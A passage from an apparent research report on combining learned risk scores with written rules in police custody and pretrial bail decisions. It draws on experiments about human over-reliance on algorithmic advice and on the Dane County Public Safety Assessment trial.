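In a blind test on another 600 bad invoices, run before the entrants had added some of the checks, the model alone paid 337, the checks alone paid 174, and the combination paid 29. If their errors had been unrelated, about 98 bad invoices would have got past both. The combination did better because the model and the checks tended to make different mistakes. A rule in a custody suite would need to complement the risk score in the same way.

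The disadvantage is that false alarms from the rules add to those from the model. In the 500-invoice test, the combination held back 7 of the 200 good invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. Delaying a good payment does much less harm than wrongly keeping someone in a cell, and Handschuh and colleagues advise against this arrangement when the stricter outcome is harmful. Minimum levels therefore suit decisions about cell visits or protecting a possible victim better than decisions to detain. A force that used them for detention would also need maximum levels, because otherwise its rules could only increase the number of people detained.

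The force must also decide what happens when the score is missing. Handschuh and colleagues describe one version that assumes the cautious result and another that uses the rules alone. In a custody suite, the first version could rate everyone "high" whenever the computer failed, so using the rules alone makes more sense.

### Sending disagreements to a senior officer

Instead of letting the rule or the score win, a force can ask another person to decide:

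refer = yes, if a rule applies and its level differs from the score level

refer = no, otherwise

If the score is "low" but the threat rule gives "high", an inspector looks at the case. If no rule applies, the custody officer decides as usual.

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey, call a function that assigns each case to a person or a machine a "gating function". A good one picks whichever has the lower expected cost:

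cost if the machine decides = expected cost of its errors

cost if a person decides = expected cost of their errors + cost of asking them

A person makes the custody decision whether or not the case is referred, so the comparison is between a custody officer who has the score and a senior officer who takes more time. Referral is worthwhile if the senior officer's better decisions prevent more harm than the delay causes.

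Many of the methods that Punzi and colleagues cover refer a case when the model is uncertain. Handschuh and colleagues argue that referral should depend on conflicts or measured accuracy, and never on the model's own confidence. The former soldier's case supports their argument. With 454 of 509 votes for "low", HART's confidence was high, so a gate based on it would have accepted the forecast. A written rule about missing records would have caught the problem.

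### Rules built into the score during training

Builders can also build a rule into a learned score while they train it. A common example is a monotonic constraint, which allows the score to move in only one direction as a given factor increases. Singh and Castillo's Catalan models had one, under which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, added a constraint that compares two facts. It concerns juvenile felonies, which are serious crimes, and juvenile misdemeanours, which are lesser ones. For anyone with equal numbers of each, they required that

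score after one more felony ≥ score after one more misdemeanour

The computer then searches for the model with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ × amount by which the model breaks the rules

It starts with λ at zero and retrains with larger values until the model no longer breaks the rules.

Chen and Zhang tried this on COMPAS data from Broward County. In the raw data, people with two juvenile misdemeanours had reoffended more often than people with two juvenile felonies, but few people had more than one charge of either kind. A model without the constraint gave misdemeanours much more weight than felonies. Adding the constraint removed this pattern and left the error rate about the same, at 33.4% compared with 34.0% without it. Of the 807 people in the test data who reoffended, the constrained model identified 453 and the unconstrained model 466, but the constrained model produced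 fewer false alarms, 248 compared with 272.

Chen and Zhang give two reasons for the constraint: serious crimes are generally a stronger sign of future behaviour, and a fair system should not treat a minor offence as worse than a serious one. The fairness argument seems stronger, because the outcome in these data was any new crime, and people who commit minor crimes may reoffend more often, as the number of past drug offences in HART's "moderate" group suggests. If so, the constraint would be reasonable as policy even though it made the forecast slightly less accurate. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) accepts that a constraint with an ethical purpose may lower measured accuracy if the data are biased.

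A constraint can apply only to facts in the training data. For example, builders can stop a score from falling when someone has more violent offences on record, but they cannot make it reflect a threat that nobody entered in the database.

### Rules and score side by side

The last arrangement leaves the rules and the score separate:

output = score level, plus every rule that applies and the fact that triggered it

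The officer's screen might show "score: low" and, beneath it, "threat rule: a neighbour reported a threat to kill on Thursday". The system doesn't calculate a final risk level, so the officer has to weigh the two.

A force could organise the screen around the legal grounds for detention. Branting (2020) argues in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* that explanations of legal decisions should use legal concepts or the facts of the case. In his design, learned models identify specific facts in a document, and explicit rules connect those facts to the legal tests. In a domain name dispute, for example, a model might detect that the name contains someone's entire trademark, and a rule would then count this as evidence that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark.

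For detention after charge, a simplified version of the legal test would be

detention allowed = name in doubt OR unlikely to appear in court OR detention needed to prevent an offence OR another legal ground

If the screen showed a reoffending score only beside the ground for detention it relates to, the need to prevent an offence, an officer would be less likely to treat it as evidence for the other grounds. The officer could also see when the score was the only reason for detention.

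### When rules conflict

Suppose a man threatened a neighbour yesterday, and all his recorded offences are more than ten years old. The threat rule sets a minimum level of 3 and the rule about old offences a maximum of 2, so no level satisfies both.

The force could write an exception, such as "at most moderate if all offences are more than ten years old, unless there is a current threat". This is easy to read, but someone has to foresee the problem. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports tests on medical data of systems in which learned rules with exceptions could correct a model's uncertain predictions. The rules raised accuracy from 57.1% to 87.5% in one test, but a rule without the right exception could also overturn a correct prediction. The risk increases with the number of rules, since 20 rules form 190 pairs that might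 conflict.

A priority order can settle conflicts that nobody foresaw. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a system for payments that ranks legal requirements above company policies, and both above the model's score. The equivalent for custody would be

law > force policy > score

Ranking rules by their authority can give a different answer from always choosing the stricter one. Suppose a force's policy rates anyone arrested with a knife as at least "high" risk and tells officers to detain everyone at that level. If section 37 requires the officer to release such a suspect before charge, a system that always chose the stricter result would recommend unlawful detention. Rules of equal rank still need a tie-breaker, so the force could apply the more specific one or refer the case to a senior officer.

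The custody record should show how the score and the written rules led to the final rating, whichever takes precedence. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that evidence can be lost when a decision combines a model with a set of rules, because separate systems may log them in different formats and keep the logs for different periods. It recommends recording the score, the threshold, the rules checked and the circumstances behind the threshold. A useful entry might read "score low, raised to high by threat rule, threat reported on 3 December". If the record showed only "high", an inspector could not tell whether to question the model or the report of the threat.

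### The same cases under each arrangement

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 detainees later cause serious harm. A learned score with two levels rates 200 people "high", including 60 of those 100. A written rule about recent threats applies to 50 people, all rated "low", and 10 of them later cause serious harm.

| | Score alone | Score or rule |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 250 |
| Later cause serious harm and are flagged | 60 | 70 |
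| Later cause serious harm but are missed | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 140 | 180 |

Sensitivity, the share of dangerous people the system flags, rises from 60% to 70%. The rule adds information, because 20% of the people it flags go on to cause serious harm, compared with 5% of everyone the score rated "low". But it adds four false alarms for each dangerous person it finds. By the cost-ratio formula used for HART, flagging all 50 people is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous person is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

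What the officer sees for these 50 people, and what happens to them, depends on how the force joins the rule to the score.

| Arrangement | What the officer sees for the 50 | Dangerous people flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | "Low" | 60 | 140 |
| Rule bars the score | No score, and the reason | 60 to 70 | 140 to 180 |
| Rule sets a minimum | "High", raised by the threat rule | 70 | 180 |
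| Disagreement goes to a senior officer | "Low", the threat, and a notice of referral | 60 to 70 | 140 to 180 |
| Rule built in during training | One level, with no mention of a rule | Unknown until retraining | Unknown until retraining |
| Side by side | "Low", and the threat as a separate reason | 60 to 70 | 140 to 180 |

Only the minimum guarantees the full gain, but it also brings all 40 extra false alarms. Where the table gives a range, the result depends on how people decide the 50 cases. If an inspector agreed with the rule about 8 of the 10 dangerous people and 10 of the 40 others, the system would flag 68 dangerous people with 150 false alarms. This would add far fewer false alarms per extra dangerous person flagged than the minimum does, but the 50 reviews would take an inspector twelve and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

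Two other methods rely on the custody officer. One bars the score, so the officer has to judge the threat without seeing a "low" rating. The other shows the officer both the rule's reason and the score's, but the officer can still choose the "low" rating.

Building the rule into the model during training would help only if the force's database recorded threats. The builders could then require that a recent threat never lower the score, but this would not guarantee anyone a "high" rating. The new model might also change the ratings of people outside the group of 50.

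The remaining 30 dangerous people are among the 750 detainees whom neither the score nor the rule flags, so one in 25 of this group will cause serious harm. Under every arrangement, the officer sees "low" for all 750, perhaps with a note that no rule applies, unless retraining happens to change their ratings.

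## Would written rules reduce overtrust? The argument and its tests

A written rule can show officers a fact that the score left out. This reduces over-reliance only if officers then reject wrong scores they would otherwise have accepted. Nobody appears to have tested a system combining scores and rules on working custody officers, so the hope that it would help rests on general arguments and on experiments with other people and tasks.

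### What proponents argue

Most people who want to combine rules with learned models have aims other than reducing overtrust. In *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, a review of AI in law, Zeleznikow (2023) argues that the method should suit the task. Rules suit a pension claim because the law sets out the conditions and how they fit together. Machine learning suits the division of property after a divorce, where lawyers know which factors matter but no rule fixes their weight. Zeleznikow also values rules because "a trace of the rules being used can provide an explanation".

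None of these claims is about overtrust. Zeleznikow even writes that machine-learned advice in law enforcement and sentencing is useful without an explanation, because people decide what to do with it. This assumes that people will notice bad advice.

Floris Bex, who develops AI tools with the Dutch police, argues in *AI, Law and beyond* (2024) that purely data-driven methods do not always suit legal decisions, which must be "transparent, contestable and in line with the law". In an inaugural lecture, *AI & Recht* (2026), he adds that a system needs legal rules and legal logic if its answers are to rest on arguments rather than chance correlations between words. Utrecht University's *'AI and Law must take each other seriously'* quotes a similar warning from Bex that computer science without legal understanding "overlooks the limits set by the rule of law".

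Two proposals are more closely related to custody decisions, but neither is about overtrust. Stoneman and colleagues want to add officers' expertise to statistics to improve accuracy. Oswald and colleagues would keep algorithms out of some decisions because of the harm at stake, whether or not officers defer to the score. A force could do this with a rule that bars the score from those decisions.

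The nearest thing to an argument about overtrust concerns algorithms that predict how a court will rule. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken warn that judges who must consult one may "feel an unjustified pressure to accept the predicted decision" and think less hard about the case. In their view, a prediction alone gives a judge nothing to check, but an explanation in legal terms might. They say only experiments could show whether such an explanation improves decisions.

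A combined system could be more accurate, more lawful and easier to explain without reducing over-reliance. For example, a rule might block unlawful detentions while the screen lists the legal grounds for the rest. Fewer people would be wrongly detained, and inspectors could follow the records more easily. But if officers still accepted every wrong "low" score that reached them, they would be relying on the score as much as before.

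Kolli (2025) conflates these aims in *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains*. The paper argues that showing doctors both a model's confidence and a rule-based justification gives them a "dual assurance" that "builds trust", but building trust helps only where people trust a system too little. The paper's charts use synthetic data, and it reports no test with users.

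### The four premises

The argument that written rules would reduce overtrust in custody decisions needs four premises:

1. Officers over-rely on scores partly because a bare score hides its reasons and limits.
2. Written rules show officers those reasons and limits.
3. Officers use what the rules show them to catch wrong scores.
4. Officers do not place misplaced trust in the rules themselves.

The weakest premise limits how much written rules can help. If hidden reasons and limits explain only a tenth of the cases in which officers accept a wrong score, even perfect explanations would not prevent the other nine-tenths.

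### How much over-reliance comes from hidden reasons

If people accept wrong advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, showing them the reasons should make them reject wrong advice more often. The Dutch police experiment on pursuing suspects found no clear sign of this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a more precise estimate from another task. Participants followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% of the time with a written one. They corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one.

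That small fall could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true figure with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so a large improvement is very unlikely. The study still counts the result as better reliance overall, because people made more use of good advice, but it warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

The quality of the reasons may not matter much either. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people rated how strongly they believed statements about health before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs as much as advice with none. More plausible explanations were somewhat more persuasive, but this effect was much smaller than that of getting any advice at all.

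Over-reliance also occurs when nothing important is hidden, as Skitka's flying task showed.

These results are stronger evidence against the idea that people over-rely on scores because the reasons are hidden than against the idea that they do so because the limits are hidden. The experiments mostly tested explanations of a system's advice. They did not test telling people that the system lacked a particular fact about the case. For example, a notice that HART used no records from other forces would have given a Durham officer a reason to check. Some over-reliance probably comes from not knowing what a score left out, but lack of time, anchoring and fear of blame would remain even if officers knew.

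### What a rule reveals about a score

A written rule shown beside a learned score does not usually explain the score. If HART had shown a threat rule under its forecast, the officer would have learned about the threat but not why most of the 509 trees predicted "low".

Some combined systems explain their answers, but they build the explanation separately. Zeleznikow describes Split Up, an Australian system from the 1990s that predicted how judges would divide property after a divorce. Its builders, including Stranieri and Zeleznikow, used rules for some parts of the task and neural networks for others, and drew on 103 past judgments. Once the system had an answer, a separate component assembled an argument for it from the facts, the principle linking them to the conclusion, and the legal authority for that principle. Zeleznikow calls this rationalisation, and notes that according to many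 legal theories, judges also decide first and justify the decision afterwards.

Split Up's arguments were often good. Eight family lawyers analysed three test cases, and in two of them their conclusions and reasons were close to the system's. In the third case, paid staff had done the couple's housework. Split Up and four lawyers judged that both spouses had contributed equally to the home, while the other four gave most of the credit to the spouse without a paid job.

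An explanation of this kind can hide an error. If the networks had learned an odd pattern from the 103 judgments and gave a wrong answer because of it, the system would still have presented facts, a principle and an authority, giving the user more reason to believe the answer. An officer checking a score needs grounds for doubting it, and a component that presents the strongest case for the score is unlikely to provide them.

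A rule about missing information avoids this problem, because the officer can act on it without knowing how the model works. Bex and Prakken give the example of a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian, and you know only his first name, you can reasonably assume an 80% chance that he is Italian. Once you learn that his surname is Dutch, the 80% no longer applies to him. A risk score is like the figure based on the first name, and an officer can use a written rule to identify relevant information that the score leaves out, like the surname.

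A written rule can't give the officer a corrected score. If a man has threatened to kill someone, for example, the officer can learn from the rule that a "low" score is unreliable, but not how dangerous the man is. Rules also cover only the gaps that someone foresaw. They can therefore expose a score's limits, but mainly when they identify information that is missing from the score or out of date, and much less when they only supply a justification.

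### Whether people use rules to catch errors

In experiments, seeing a system's rules improved people's understanding of it and sometimes increased the total number of correct decisions. None of the results below clearly shows that seeing the rules made people reject wrong advice more often.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test, reported in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy adults in the Netherlands to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to choose insulin doses with a computer's advice. One group also saw an if-then rule, for example that the advice would have been different above a certain temperature. A second saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been. A third saw no explanation.

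The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, 45 participants had to predict the computer's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor but no better at predicting the advice. They also had a stronger sense of understanding the system than people who had seen no explanations. Across all participants, however, this sense of understanding was unrelated to how well they did.

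The second experiment tested what 45 other people did when the computer was wrong. Some of its rules had the wrong thresholds. For example, the dose should have been higher when the weather was hotter than 26 degrees, but the computer raised it only above 31. The advice was right in 12 of the 18 practice situations, and participants learned after each decision whether their own choice had been correct, so they had a chance to discover where the rules failed. In the 30 test situations that followed, people who saw the rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make correct decisions more often.

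That increase in following advice is uncertain. It barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded a participant in the rule group who had followed the advice just a third of the time. Each group had about 15 people. The experiment is better evidence that the rules brought no large benefit than that they did harm.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed because each covered a single decision and left out the underlying causes. A participant could see that the threshold was 31 degrees but not why. Custody rules could include the reason for each rule, such as "HART has no access to other forces' records", which might make the rules easier for officers to question.

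Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, got a more encouraging result from a task closer to government work. Participants, most of them master's students, decided whether to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit. Some had no help. Others saw a suggestion based on written rules and could look up the rules and data behind it. A third group saw a suggestion from a machine-learning model with an estimate of its certainty. In both assisted groups, half the suggestions were wrong. The table shows how many of the 30 cases participants got right on average. "Experienced" participants included international students who had applied for a visa themselves.

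| Help given | Inexperienced | Experienced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 25.20 | 23.20 |
| Machine learning | 23.13 | 26.17 | 24.65 |
| Written rules | 24.33 | 27.27 | 25.80 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that participants found more of the mistakes when they had rules. Participants averaged 5.35 errors with machine learning and 4.20 with rules, which is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it. The difference reflects reduced over-reliance only if participants rejected more of the wrong suggestions, and they may instead have accepted more of the right ones.

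The averages show that participants were not deferring blindly, since someone who accepted every suggestion would have got only 15 cases right. Participants in the rules group accepted on average at most 4.2 of the 15 wrong suggestions, or 28%, even if all their errors came from accepting wrong suggestions.

Surprisingly, the suggestions also helped, even though advice that is wrong half the time gives no guidance by itself on a yes-or-no decision. The benefit must have come from something else, such as the prompt to think again or the rules on the screen. Participants may have used the rules as a checklist for deciding the case themselves. This could work well for legal questions in custody, such as whether there are grounds to detain someone after charge. It is less likely to work for forecasts, because the cases Janssen and colleagues chose had a correct legal answer, while an officer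 cannot work out from rules whether a particular man will reoffend.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The planned groups add up to 180 people, but the description of recruitment could mean far fewer. The rules and the model also made different kinds of mistakes, and the rules' mistakes may have been easier to spot. Janssen and colleagues think a combination of methods would probably do better than either alone, but they did not test this.

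Examples of past cases might help people more than rules do. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people predicted incomes and classified biographies with help from a model that was right 62.5% of the time. Explaining which features the model had used did not significantly change their accuracy. When shown similar examples, they were more accurate than either unaided people or the model alone, although the improvement over unaided people was only borderline for incomes. They followed correct advice more often and did no worse when the model was wrong. A written rule is probably more like the explanation than the examples, because it also names the facts that count.

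But examples can also lead people to excuse mistakes. *Evaluating XAI* found that examples increased people's tendency to follow advice, and *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) suggests how. In its first experiment, 165 people judged a program that reads handwritten digits. When they saw similar examples from the program's training data, they rated its wrong answers as more correct, presumably because the program had followed mislabelled examples. An officer who sees three similar suspects who did not reoffend might likewise excuse a wrong "low" rating.

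Zeleznikow also reports a test by Branting and colleagues in which a system highlighted the passages of a legal case that had most influenced its prediction. The highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of the 61 participants' decisions.

### Why a rule needs new information

An officer can catch a wrong score only if there is some sign that it is wrong. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) looked for such signs by comparing COMPAS scores for 1,000 American defendants with the predictions that online workers had made in Dressel and Farid's experiment.

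| Who predicted correctly | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both COMPAS and the workers | 49.0% |
| COMPAS only | 16.2% |
| The workers only | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

COMPAS and the workers were each right about 65% of the time. Always choosing the correct prediction when the two differed would have raised accuracy to 81%, but Tan and colleagues could not find a reliable way to choose. Both sets of predictions depended heavily on age and the number of prior offences, and the defendants on whom the predictions differed looked much like the others on those two measures.

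Tan and colleagues then trained models on only the disputed cases. The best model used the recorded facts and both sets of predictions. It scored 0.60 on the ranking measure that Portela and colleagues also used, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model without the COMPAS scores got 0.59.

A rule that restates facts already in the score, such as "treat three violent offences as a warning", will therefore do little to help an officer find the score's mistakes. A rule about a recent threat or another force's records could help, because it adds information the score lacks. The online workers saw only short descriptions of the defendants, so the study does not show how well an officer who had met them would have done.

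### When no rule applies

Officers may also trust the rules too much, even when no rule applies. An officer who sees "low" and no warning might conclude that the system has checked for every known danger. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment is good evidence for this worry, because students did worse with an alert system that gave no alert than with no system at all.

In the example of 1,000 detainees, the threat rule flagged 10 additional dangerous people, but it would bring no net benefit if officers then overlooked 10 others they would have noticed without it.

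Bex and Prakken describe a related danger, that judges will treat the predicted outcome as normal and depart from it only in exceptional circumstances. A list of written exceptions could strengthen that habit, because an officer whose reason for distrusting a score isn't on the list may doubt that it counts.

A force can reply that the screen could show what the system checked and what it did not, for example "no threats in our records since Monday; other forces' records not checked", instead of "no rule applies". That would probably be safer than a blank space, but officers would have more to read in every case and may stop reading a notice that rarely changes.

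### When the rule and the score agree

A "high" score and a matching rule may give only one reason to detain, even though they look like two. If both count violent offences, their agreement adds little.

When COMPAS and the online workers agreed, they were right 72% of the time, compared with about 65% for each alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right about 78% of the time when they agreed. People who treat overlapping sources as independent will therefore be too confident when those sources agree.

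One answer is to show an agreeing rule only when it rests on a fact the score did not use. Another is to label each source clearly, but this may backfire. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also compared a single recommendation with separate advice for each kind of input the system used. Participants who saw the separate advice corrected wrong recommendations less often. This result may not carry over to a score and a human-written rule, because the separate advice all came from one AI system. Still, it is a reason to test whether a side-by-side display makes officers more critical.

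### Whether rules bring back human error

Police forces adopted scores partly because officers' judgement is inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Rules drawn from the same officers could bring those faults back. In the Durham results that Thompson reported, HART's clearest advantage was in identifying people who would not reoffend, and a rule that raised risk levels based on officers' hunches could remove that advantage.

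Tan and colleagues' data give another reason for concern. Online workers who knew the defendants' race gave Black defendants higher risk ratings than workers who did not know it, though the difference was only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale and the two sets of ratings came from different people.

The usual reply is that people can inspect a written rule. Zeleznikow argues that bias is evident in rule-based systems because they are transparent, whereas a learned model can absorb it from past cases without anyone noticing. This is a fair point about the wording of a rule. A lawyer would quickly object to "raise the level for anyone from this estate", and a police force could test a less obvious rule on past cases from each group.

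This reply is weaker when the rule contains a vague term. If a rule depends on a "credible" threat, an officer may find threats more credible when they come from people he already distrusts. The written rule would look neutral, and the record would show that he had applied it. A similar problem can arise without prejudice. In Split Up's third test case, eight specialists with the same facts divided four to four on how to count paid housework. Whoever writes the rule has to choose one side, and users may never learn that experts disagreed.

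### When the rule decides

If a rule automatically raises a "low" score to "high", the officer can no longer accept a wrong "low" but may accept a wrong "high" because a rule produced it. The second insulin experiment tested trust in faulty rules. Participants got feedback during practice but still did not outperform people who had never seen the rules.

Zeleznikow's example of rule-based automation gone wrong is Robodebt, in which an Australian government computer system told thousands of people that they owed money to the benefits agency. A submission to the official inquiry, which Zeleznikow helped write, argued that automation suits prescriptive rules but that people must handle the discretionary part of a decision. It also warned that "a transparent, traceable decision will still deliver an unjust decision" if the law behind it is unjust. Robodebt is evidence that a bad rule can do widespread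 harm, but it is weaker evidence about deference, because the objection was that a computer made a check that people should have made.

Having officers defer to a rule instead of a score can still be an improvement. People can take time to write a rule, get legal advice and test it, while an officer at three in the morning has only a few minutes to decide. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the force can correct it once for everybody. Some rules also deserve deference, such as one that forbids an unlawful detention, and an officer should follow that rule without weighing up whether to do so.

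The facts that trigger a rule need more scrutiny than the rule's authority does. A rule about threats may be sound in general and still produce a wrong "high" rating because a neighbour lied or a clerk entered the wrong name. The officer must therefore be able to see the report that triggered the rule, question it and record why it is wrong.

The case for rules that withhold an unreliable score is stronger than the case for rules that explain it. Withholding a score that the force knows is unreliable stops officers from relying on it, without depending on them to notice, understand and act on a warning under pressure. Officers must then decide without the score's help, and their decisions may be no better.

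### What a test on custody officers would need

Bex and Prakken say that user studies with real legal decision-makers are now rare. They were more common in the late 1980s and 1990s, when Dutch researchers tested rule-based support on civil servants who decided benefit claims. Bex argues in *AI, Law and beyond* that developers can learn a system's real effect only by deploying it at scale with real users. An experiment with custody officers would be a sensible step before such a deployment, and it would need to include several kinds of case.

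| Score | Rule | What the case would test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Applies, and is right | Whether officers use the rule to catch the error |
| Wrong | None applies | Whether officers treat the absence of a warning as clearance |
| Right | Applies, and is wrong | Whether officers defer to the rule instead |
| Wrong | Applies, and is wrong in the same way | Whether agreement makes officers more confident |

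The errors would have to be ones that officers could recognise at the time. One group of officers would see the score alone and another would see the score with the rules. A third group should see the score and the same extra facts without any rule. If the third group caught as many errors as the group with the rules, the benefit would come from the information, and a force could get it by improving its case files.

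The study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose officers accept 60% of wrong scores without rules and 45% with them. Researchers would need about 170 decisions on wrong scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each officer decided several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

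## Systems that already combine scores and rules

Courts, police forces and an immigration agency have used scores and written rules together for years. The best evidence comes from American courts, some of which let researchers test the combination in randomised trials.

### From points to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table for decisions on release before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. It turns a person's age, current charge and criminal record into three results: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of an arrest for violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights seem to come from a statistical model, rounded to whole numbers. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*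 (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points.

| Fact about the person | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge is pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
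| Prior sentence of incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 if more than once | 1, or 2 if more than once | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

Two scales then convert the totals into scores. For missing court, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4, and 5 or 6 points give a score of 5. For a new arrest, 5 or 6 points give a score of 4, and 7 or 8 points give a score of 5. Four or more points set the violence flag.

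The points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the results into a recommendation. These rules are called the decision-making framework. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework recommended cash bail automatically if the violence flag was set, if the person had been extradited, or if the charge was one of several serious violent offences. For everyone else, a matrix gave the recommendation:

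signature bond, if both scores are below 5

cash bail, otherwise

A signature bond lets the person leave without paying, while cash bail requires a deposit first. This is simplified, because the full framework also recommended a bail amount and a level of supervision.

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for an assault that is not on the list of serious offences. He has a pending shoplifting charge, his only conviction was for a non-violent misdemeanour, and he missed a court date last year.

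missing court = 1 (pending charge) + 1 (conviction) + 2 (missed date) = 4 points, score 4

new arrest = 3 (pending charge) + 1 (conviction) + 1 (missed date) = 5 points, score 4

violence flag = 2 (violent offence) + 1 (pending charge) + 1 (conviction) = 4 points, flag set

The matrix alone would give him a signature bond, but the flag overrides it, so the recommendation is cash bail. He has no violent conviction. Without the point for the shoplifting charge, his flag total would be 3 and he would get a signature bond.

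The result of even this simple rule depends on its wording. Ben-Michael and colleagues' table counts a charge pending at the time of the arrest, while *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), counts one pending at the time of the offence. If the man committed the assault in March, was charged with shoplifting in April and was arrested for the assault in May, only the first wording sets the flag.

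San Francisco uses more rules based on the charge. Statistics Without Borders, a volunteer group, describes four steps: calculate the scores, check for charges that automatically rule out a recommendation to release, apply the matrix, and check for charges that "bump up" the result. According to California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped to write this framework. Both kinds of charge rule can only make a recommendation stricter, so they set a minimum level of strictness, and rules of that kind are poorly suited to decisions to detain.

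*PSA Requirements* (2022), the conditions of use set by the tool's support organisation, APPR, forbids courts to merge the tool's three results into one score. This meets the Partnership on AI's objection to tools that mix missed hearings with new arrests. But a matrix like Dane County's partly undoes the separation, because it recommends cash bail when either the missed-hearing score or the new-arrest score is high.

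### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner sets bail at a first hearing soon after arrest. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a PSA printout for only half of the hearings. The printout contained the scores, the facts behind them and the framework's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which made the choice of hearings essentially random.

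PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing that shows how a commissioner might use the printout. The man had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. Using a score to settle a close case is not over-reliance, unless the file gives good reason to distrust the score.

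In their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrest, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. In an interim report on the first year, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) also found that bail types and amounts varied much less with the printout, so it seems to have made decisions more consistent.

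The trial found no significant difference in new arrests, which followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it. It also found none in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The PSA may sort people better elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

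The second explanation is that the type of bail made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, changing the type of bail could have prevented little misconduct, even with a perfect score. The lack of effect on outcomes is therefore weak evidence about how well commissioners used the printout.

### Whether commissioners deferred, and whether they decided better

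*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines the decisions using 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| What the commissioner did | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the framework's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail when it recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
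| Gave a signature bond when it recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioners followed the framework's advice three times out of four when they saw it (right-hand column), but they would have made the same decision 70% of the time anyway (left-hand column). On balance, the printout reduced disagreement by less than a fifth, from about 30% of cases to about 25%. A county that had only the right-hand column might report just the higher figure, and critics might take that as deference. The commissioners also rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so they were not trusting the framework blindly.

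Deciding whether the printout improved their decisions is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if someone on a signature bond went on to miss court or offend, or if someone got cash bail but would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The second kind of mistake is invisible. But because chance formed the two groups, each should contain about the same share of people who would have caused no trouble. Every extra one of them who gets a signature bond is one fewer who gets cash bail needlessly. This gives

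change in wrong decisions = change in signature bonds that went badly − change in signature bonds that went well

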